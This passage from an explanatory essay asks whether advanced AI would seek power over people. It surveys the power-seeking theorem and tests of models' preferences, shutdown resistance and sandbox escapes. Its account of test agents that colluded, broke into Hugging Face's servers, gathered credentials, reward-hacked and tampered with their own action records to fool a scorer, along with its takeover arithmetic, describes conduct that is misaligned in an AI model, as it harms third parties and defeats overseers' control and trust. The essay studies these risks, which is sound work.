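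This answers the coffee robot example, but the answer could weaken as a machine gains information. A machine that has studied people's preferences for years may be nearly certain what they want, and then it has little reason to wait for their decision. That would be fine if it were right, but if it were wrong, it would ignore people just when they most needed to stop it. The robot in the game also starts with the goal of serving the person. According to the orthogonality thesis, no amount of intelligence guarantees such a goal, so a machine's makers would have to supply it.

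### The power-seeking theorem

The coffee robot shows that one goal can make self-protection worthwhile. Claiming that most goals do so requires a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) provided one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and used it to prove a theorem. They used Markov decision processes, in which the world has a set of states, the agent's actions lead from one state to another, and each state gives the agent a reward. Their agent always follows an optimal policy, a plan that earns the most reward possible.

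Imagine a robot that must choose between shutting down, a state it can never leave, and entering a room. From the room it can go on to one of three states and stay there: making coffee, making tea or sweeping the floor. The robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it heads for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the robot will choose the room three times in four.

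The same result holds for any four different rewards, without random draws. They can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders, and the highest reward falls in the branch in 18 of them. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these rearrangements. They proved that in a broad class of environments, at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger set of options. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment with one shutdown state and three others. They added that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

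Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value of the best the agent could do from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the present state, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

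An optimal agent doesn't always seek power, even in this sense. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first move is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

The theorem covers only optimal agents in environments with finitely many states. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, although designers usually try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in many real tasks the agent cannot see the whole situation, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

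### Keeping options open and ruling people

The conjecture is the part that bears on whether machines would rule people, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the example with the fork, the robot avoids shutdown because it can do more in the room, but the room has no people in it to rule. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

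Gallow develops this objection by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and using decision theory to work out what it would probably do. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. One-off decisions are a poor test of whether an agent would acquire resources, since resources are useful mainly for what one can do with them later. But even a tendency to keep more choices open is not the same as seeking power. More options take more time to consider, and having more of them than everyone else can cause resentment.

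Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him do many things he wants to do, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An argument that power would be useful to a machine therefore leaves out what the machine would have to give up to get it. In the coffee example, we could know p without knowing whether c is smaller. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for something to "promote" a goal at all, and argues that Bostrom's argument needs an answer.

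The philosopher David Thorstad adds that the argument requires agents to seek a very large amount of power. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. He accepts that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in rival states.

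Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 final states and the room still has three, the highest of 100 random rewards has a 97% chance of being in Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland and leave people alone. If that is right, the danger has an easy remedy. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can't infer much from the number of states about what such an agent would do about shutdown either.

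### Whether trained goals are like random draws

Even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power, developers do not pick goals at random. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the theorem by imagining his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Suppose he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best choice in three-quarters of the possible arrangements of these values, but that does not give Thorstad a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random. Likewise, a machine trained on a great deal of human writing and corrected by its developers does not get its goals at random.

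Grace suggests that the errors from training may be small. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone who lists human values may forget a vital one, while a system that learns from many examples may get all of them approximately right. She admits that we don't know how close is close enough. A machine with the wrong goal might also have a reason to hide it, whereas learning what a face looks like gives a system no reason to deceive the people who check the picture.

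Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer supports Pinker's point that capable systems understand what people mean, but it is weak evidence about motive, because a machine with dangerous goals could give the same answer.

### The case that remains

The best defence of instrumental convergence does not rely on counting goals. People chose the coffee robot's goal rather than drawing it at random. It was exactly what they wanted, but it left out other things they cared about. The condition c + h < pV applies whether the goal is coffee, paper clips or a cure for cancer, as long as the machine values the outcome and being switched off would prevent it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by treating the human power to override a machine as an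 obstacle to any goal that persists over time, which gives the machine some incentive to escape that power. But the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, and the paper concedes that this is not enough for a prediction without knowing the incentive's size.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. We often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the details of its goal matter less if it can control everything and so pursue almost any goal.

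Suppose a machine would achieve 50 per cent of its goal by working under human control, 100 per cent if it took over, and nothing if it tried and failed. If it cares only about the expected result, it will try once its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If working for people already achieved 90 per cent of its goal, it would need a chance above 90 per cent. Greater capability raises the chance of success, so it makes an attempt more attractive even if the machine's goal stays the same. LeCun and Pinker do not answer this part of the argument.

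But if the machine also had an aversion to ruling people that lowered the value of a takeover by 60 points, a takeover would be worth only 40, less than the 50 it could get by cooperating. It would not try to take over even if it were certain to succeed. Thorstad's honest man at the bank is in the same position. We cannot use decision theory to determine whether training can give a machine such an aversion, strong enough to hold in situations its developers never thought of.

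## What tests and incidents show about the goals of AI systems

Experiments can partly answer whether training can make a machine averse to taking power, and researchers have begun running them on language models. They test whether more capable models more often favour power for themselves, resist being switched off or exceed their authority. None of these models could rule anyone, so the tests can only pick up early signs.

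### Preferences in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and each model had to answer "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders.

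From the answers they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies at random around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76 per cent of the time.

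Such numbers are meaningful only if the model's choices are consistent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no ranking of the three. Choosing at random between each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The more capable models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest models cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which depends on physical force, from non-coercive power. The models they tested had a moderate tendency to prefer outcomes that gave an AI more non-coercive power, and this tendency was about equal in weak and strong models. The more capable a model was, the more it tended to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions.

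Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals predicts this. But Mazeika and colleagues point out that disliking a described change is different from resisting a real one, and they did not find that current models resist real changes.

A model's choice between "A" and "B" may not show how it would act, because the answer has no consequences for the model and its training data included many stories in which decent characters turn down power. Mazeika and colleagues partly met this objection by also asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The preferences therefore carry over from one kind of question to another, but neither kind tests what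 a model would do.

### Leading prompts

Another approach is to put a model in a situation where seeking power would help it. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios designed to bring out behaviour that the theory of instrumental goals predicts, such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or making copies of itself. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran it on six versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available language models.

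Each prompt ended with one of two instructions. One was to prioritise finishing the task without interruption and to keep control of the resources needed for it. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the behaviour in question. The table gives the percentage that did. "4B" and "30B" stand for 4 and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

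| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraging ending | Forbidding ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, text prediction only | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 30B, text prediction only | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 4B, trained for longer reasoning | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B, trained for longer reasoning | 73.2 | 4.2 |

A sentence or two at the end of the prompt changed the rate by a factor of up to 29. A report that a model schemes in most scenarios may therefore mainly reflect the wording of the prompt. Model size made little difference by comparison. When the ending forbade the behaviour, the larger trained models did slightly better, but the difference between 4.2 and 2.8 per cent is a single response, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few points. When the ending encouraged it, the larger model did worse in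 one pair of trained models and better in the other.

Critics of such tests object that the model is playing a role in a scenario someone else wrote. Hoscilowicz largely accepts this. The labels describe the model's outputs, which fit several incompatible accounts of what happens inside it. On this view, the important question is whether people can reliably suppress the behaviour, and with trained models they mostly could. This is reassuring only if the right people write the prompt, because a model that gives up power when told to may also seize it when told to. Hoscilowicz therefore thinks the main danger from very capable open models might be misuse by people.

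### Shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that tested models' actions instead of their opinions. Partway through a series of questions, the models learned that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut them down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, and concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. But the paper argues that, for twelve of the models, most of the results could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

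A model that keeps answering after a shutdown notice may be protecting itself, or it may be giving its original task priority over the notice. The two are hard to tell apart unless the model has been clearly asked to shut down and knows why. Either way the model doesn't stop, but in the second case a clearer instruction may be enough to fix the problem.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also separates three easily confused claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that without substantial intervention some future systems will too, and that some of those will resist even when doing so leads to an existential catastrophe. An experiment with a list of questions can support the first claim and, to some extent, the second, but it provides very little evidence about the third.

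### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents harmed a real company, though nobody had asked them to act maliciously. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but from 8 July many of them were in contact with one another, and on 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

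Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

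Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. At most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched attacked anyone, but that share is misleadingly low because most of them never came across the board.

The motive seemed fairly mild in early accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

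Wijk and colleagues reached different conclusions on both points. Many agents already had the flag but believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained it as intended. The agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how that scorer worked, and less to find answers. They also recognised that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

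The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version in use did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

These conclusions about motive rest largely on the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, which may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour. However, the agents discussed their cheating openly, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of interest in disguising the reasoning. A more serious weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the roughly 1,300 transcripts, because many were millions of words or word fragments long and three people could not read them all. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was supposed to be examining. The investigators also could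 not question the main model.

### Overreach and the wish to rule

OpenAI classes much of this behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. In an older example, a program that played a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes that language models often learned to exploit without being told to. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complex cheating, which became more frequent during the run.

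A simple calculation shows why cheating would be most attractive on tasks that an agent cannot do. Let a task be worth V to the agent. Honest work succeeds with probability q and cheating with probability s, and h is the value the agent loses by cheating, for example because it has some aversion to it. Cheating is the better choice if:

h < (s − q)V

If honest work succeeds 60 per cent of the time and cheating 30 per cent, an agent has no reason to cheat, even if it has no aversion to cheating. If the task can't be done honestly, a 5 per cent chance of getting away with it is enough to make cheating worthwhile, unless the agent's aversion is worth at least 5 per cent of the value of completing the task.

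The incident fits this pattern. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Part of the difference is because an agent that solves its task has no reason to keep looking around. Even so, agents that wished to rule would have wanted access to other people's servers whether their task was hard or easy.

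At least a fifth of the agents in the main dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process, which is odd behaviour for anything with a survival instinct.

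LeCun and Zador could therefore say, probably correctly, that the agents had no drive to dominate, but the lack of such a drive did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Access to computers is a form of power, so this closely matches what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

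The agents did not rule in the sense of holding power that people cannot take back. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert drew attention to them, but the agents had been in contact for 11 days by then. OpenAI says that the monitoring it later applied to such tests would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Most of the company's delay was in noticing the problem, which is the first term in Wiener's inequality.

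The agents showed some aversion to what they were doing, though its strength varied widely. A few read the message board and left. "Clearly unethical. We won't," one of them wrote in its reasoning. Some objected to particular tactics, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate with other agents too readily.

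Circumstances mattered as much here as in the staged scenarios. OpenAI ran the tests without most of the instructions and safeguards that surround its public products. In a follow-up test with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, but the size of the effect is in line with what Hoscilowicz found with a much simpler change of prompt.

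### Alignment findings for the newest models

Developers release each major model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later.

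In November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again with a rating of "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agreed with the rating. But he also describes such ratings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", since the developer gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgment call.

The results of one test behind the rating are easier to compare across models. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, Sonnet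 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its system card, yet it left the sandbox less than a sixth as often. This suggests that greater capability does not by itself lead to more overreach. Anthropic had also found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. However, in tests of models working as agents without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Models are also known to overstep outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions that covered the company's own internal use of Claude.

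The low sandbox rates may flatter the models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Suppose a model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so at a rate r. If it suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios, the measured rate is:

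measured rate = (1 − s) × r

If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in half of the scenarios, its measured rate of 3.1 per cent would mean a true rate of 6.2 per cent. For suspicion alone to explain the whole fall from 39 per cent, the model would have to suspect a test in 92 per cent of scenarios. That seems high, though a task that can be solved only by breaking out of a flimsy sandbox looks rather like a test. Better training probably accounts for much of the fall, but these figures don't show how much.

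### From these models to far more capable ones

An AI system that overreaches less often can still do more harm. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of an earlier model, Mowshowitz noted that the model made the usual overeager mistakes less often than any predecessor, but that people would give it more important work and supervise it less. Expected harm is the rate of failure multiplied by the harm each failure does. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the sandbox rate fell by a factor of about 13. If a later model improved by as much again but each failure did 100 times the damage, expected harm would be about eight times as high.

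Tests of this size also cannot rule out rare behaviour. If a model behaved perfectly in 1,800 independent scenarios, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate was below about 1 in 600. At that rate, a system doing a million tasks a day would fail about 1,700 times a day. Most of those failures would be trivial, but a system able to take over a country could do so in a single attempt.

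The hardest problem is that a much more capable system would face choices that present systems do not. Until a takeover is likely to succeed, a machine that values it only for its results may behave just like one with no interest in power. The July attack is some evidence that today's models are not waiting for such a chance, because agents that were waiting would be unlikely to have revealed their abilities for the sake of a test score. But this evidence applies only to those models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own case that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

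Researchers could extrapolate more safely if they knew why the newer models overreach less. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour of OpenAI's agents arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, search the training data and, ideally, retrain models without parts of it to see whether the behaviour disappears. A more capable successor trained in the same way will probably stay within its authority if the current model has learned to do so in general, but it may well find new ways to overreach if the current model has learned only to avoid the kinds its developers test for.

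## Whether the more intelligent rule among people and animals

Nobody can yet test a machine far more intelligent than people, so both sides argue from cases in which some people or animals had an advantage over others. Sceptics point out that the cleverest people seldom run countries, while those who fear AI note that gorillas survive only where people let them.

### Test scores of people in power

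Sweden has unusually good data on the intelligence of powerful people, because its army used to test almost every man at about the age of 18. A written test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with each point equal to about half a standard deviation. Psychologists interviewed those who scored 5 or more and gave them a leadership score for traits such as initiative and emotional stability.

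*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The average man had a cognitive score of 5.1. The table gives averages for 2011, and its last column converts the cognitive scores to the IQ scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15).

| Occupation | Leadership score | Cognitive score | Rough IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
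| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 103 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.8 | 5.9 | 106 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.2 | 109 |
| Members of parliament | 6.6 | 6.4 | 110 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.8 | 6.7 | 113 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.5 | 6.8 | 113 |
| Academic economists | 5.9 | 7.0 | 115 |
| Doctors | 6.5 | 7.4 | 118 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores in the table, but they work under laws made by members of parliament, who scored a point lower. Barak and Edelman take these figures as a sign that leading is less intellectually demanding than practicing medicine.

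But the same data show that intelligence helps people gain power. Cognitive scores rose at every step from unsuccessful candidate to member of parliament. Elected politicians also scored higher than their brothers, and this gap was 70 per cent as large as the gap between the politicians and the whole population. Family background therefore explains only a minor part of their advantage.

The average score of people at the top also doesn't tell us how much a high score improves someone's chances of getting there. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the army's scores for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median chief executive of a large company, one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), had a higher cognitive score than 83 per cent of men. That may not sound exceptional, but 17 per cent of these chief executives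 came from the top 4 per cent of men. Compared with everyone else, a man in that top group was this many times as likely to run a large company:

(17/4) / (83/96) ≈ 4.9

Intelligence was still far from enough to make someone a chief executive. The interview score counted nearly twice as much as the cognitive score in predicting who got the job, and each extra centimetre of height counted the same as 0.9 IQ points. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of these traits than the typical holder of the job, yet did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. A lack of interest in running a company probably doesn't explain this, because they had chosen careers in management.

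Data on pay are less clear. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,387 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Fortune (2023) reports that average cognitive ability stopped rising above about 600,000 kronor a year, and that the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, so the plateau may not be real.

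### How followers see intelligent leaders

Psychologists have more often studied leadership on a smaller scale, such as in teams and companies. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. If both traits are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, the chance that the more intelligent of two random people is also the better leader is:

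1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, the more intelligent of two people would rank higher in leadership 59 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance. The correlation was weaker when intelligence was measured by a written test than when other people judged it, so part of it may arise because people assume that their leaders are clever.

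Too much intelligence might even make a leader less popular. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, collected ratings of 379 mid-level managers from 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and superiors. They had scores from a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 of the managers. On eight of ten measures of good leadership, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

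Dean Keith Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. In his model, leaders influence people who are less intelligent than they are, but only those within one standard deviation, because the rest can't follow what the leader says. People who are more intelligent than the leader find fault and reduce the leader's influence. For a leader who is z standard deviations above the group's average, with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution:

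influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

This is greatest when z is 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected a peak at 124, close to the one they found.

These ratings measure how leaders come across, which can differ from how well they lead. Simonton's work on American presidents suggests that the most brilliant performed better in office but won elections by the narrowest margins. His model also assumes that clever leaders won't simplify their message, since that would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A language model can explain the same plan to a child and to a professor in separate conversations, so this assumption doesn't fit AI well.

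### How far the human data reach

The main objection to using these data to predict what machines will do is that human intelligence varies so little. Mayors and doctors differ by about nine IQ points. The top Swedish score goes to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, about one man in 25, so a clever student and a genius get the same score.

Extending the results beyond the human range quickly leads to absurd predictions. The curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted is a parabola with its peak at an IQ of 120, so it predicts the same rating for a manager with an IQ of 160 as for one with an IQ of 80. A straight line is no safer to extend. With a correlation of 0.27, it predicts that someone with an IQ of 250, which is 10 standard deviations above average, would be 2.7 standard deviations above average in leadership, and so a better leader than over 99 per cent of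 people. That prediction can't be checked because nobody has an IQ that high.

A small difference may matter little even when a large one would decide the outcome. On a 300-kilometre trip, driving at 120 kilometres an hour instead of 100 saves half an hour, which a driver can lose by stopping for lunch. An aeroplane flying at 800 kilometres an hour would cover the distance in 23 minutes. Someone who had only seen cars might underestimate how much speed can affect who arrives first.

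The objection is sound, but it only removes a piece of the sceptics' evidence. It doesn't show that a machine far more intelligent than people would gain power. The Swedish data are still relevant to power that people give away, because voters and company boards clearly look for things besides intelligence. A machine that needed their approval would have to satisfy them on those too.

Barak and Edelman doubt that a large advantage in intelligence would help with manipulation, since nobody can easily persuade a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. They may be right about persuasion, but a dog's owner still decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it has puppies.

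### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Bostrom made the comparison with animals central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Gorillas are much stronger than people but less intelligent, and their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argued that humanity's fate could likewise come to depend on superintelligent machines. Russell called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019).

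People can control the fate of gorillas without wishing them harm, and the gorillas have no say in it. Farmers who cleared the forests mostly just wanted the land. The number of mountain gorillas fell to a few hundred, and it has risen to a little over 1,000 only because people decided to protect them.

Individual intelligence may not be the main reason people rule other animals. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people were rare and had little power over other apes. Barak and Edelman think that people's ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the gap in intelligence between one person and one chimpanzee. They point out that the scientific revolution helped the economy grow perhaps 10,000-fold, although people had much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. In their example, Newton could go further than Archimedes because he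 lived later and had more knowledge to build on.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a detailed case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate as a staple, but apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe to eat. They wasted away and died in a place where the Yandruwandha had lived for generations. There is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent, but they lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had inherited.

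In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent. This suggests that young children are ahead of apes mainly in learning from others. But humans gave the tests, so the apes had to learn from another species. Adults may also have advantages in reasoning that toddlers do not yet have.

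Growing up among people doesn't give a chimpanzee a human level of ability. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began to raise a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua never learned to talk, but by the time the experiment ended nine months later, Donald had begun to imitate her barks for food. The ability to absorb a culture is itself a mental ability, and people have far more of it than chimpanzees. Culture may therefore explain how human intelligence led to power without making intelligence any less necessary.

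Henrich also published a model in 2004 of how a group's skills can grow or decay. Everyone tries to copy the group's most skilled member. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, and occasionally one turns out better than the original. In a group of N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is seven times β, skills improve only in groups of more than about 600 people. In smaller groups they decay, even if nobody becomes less intelligent. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians after rising seas cut Tasmania off, though some archaeologists dispute this.

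A copy of a trained AI model has the same skills as the original, so α is zero and no group is too small to keep what it has learned. A company can run thousands of copies, and they can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did before and during the attack on Hugging Face. Language models also learn from much of what people have written over the centuries. If people came to dominate other apes mainly by accumulating and sharing knowledge, that gives us little reason to think AI could not dominate people.

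The comparison with apes shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that bears it no ill will. But this is a single case, and gorillas did not create people. Gorillas could not test early humans for dangerous tendencies, retrain them or switch them off. AI developers can do all of this with their systems, though so far with mixed success. People also never depended on gorillas the way machines now depend on people for electricity and chips.

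### Cortés and Pizarro

Nobody has shown that the Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, yet each conquest began with a few hundred men and ended with the defeat of an empire of millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI system might likewise need only a modest advantage in technology and cunning to take over.

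Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, where he was surrounded by thousands of attendants. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour and horses, which their opponents lacked. They also planned well. Cortés's men built 13 small warships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Pizarro took a ruler hostage, as Cortés had.

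Most of the army that took Tenochtitlan was not Spanish. Cortés had roughly 900 Spaniards in the final siege and, by many estimates, at least 75,000 allies from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac some years before Pizarro arrived. His sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro reached Cajamarca. Pizarro also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

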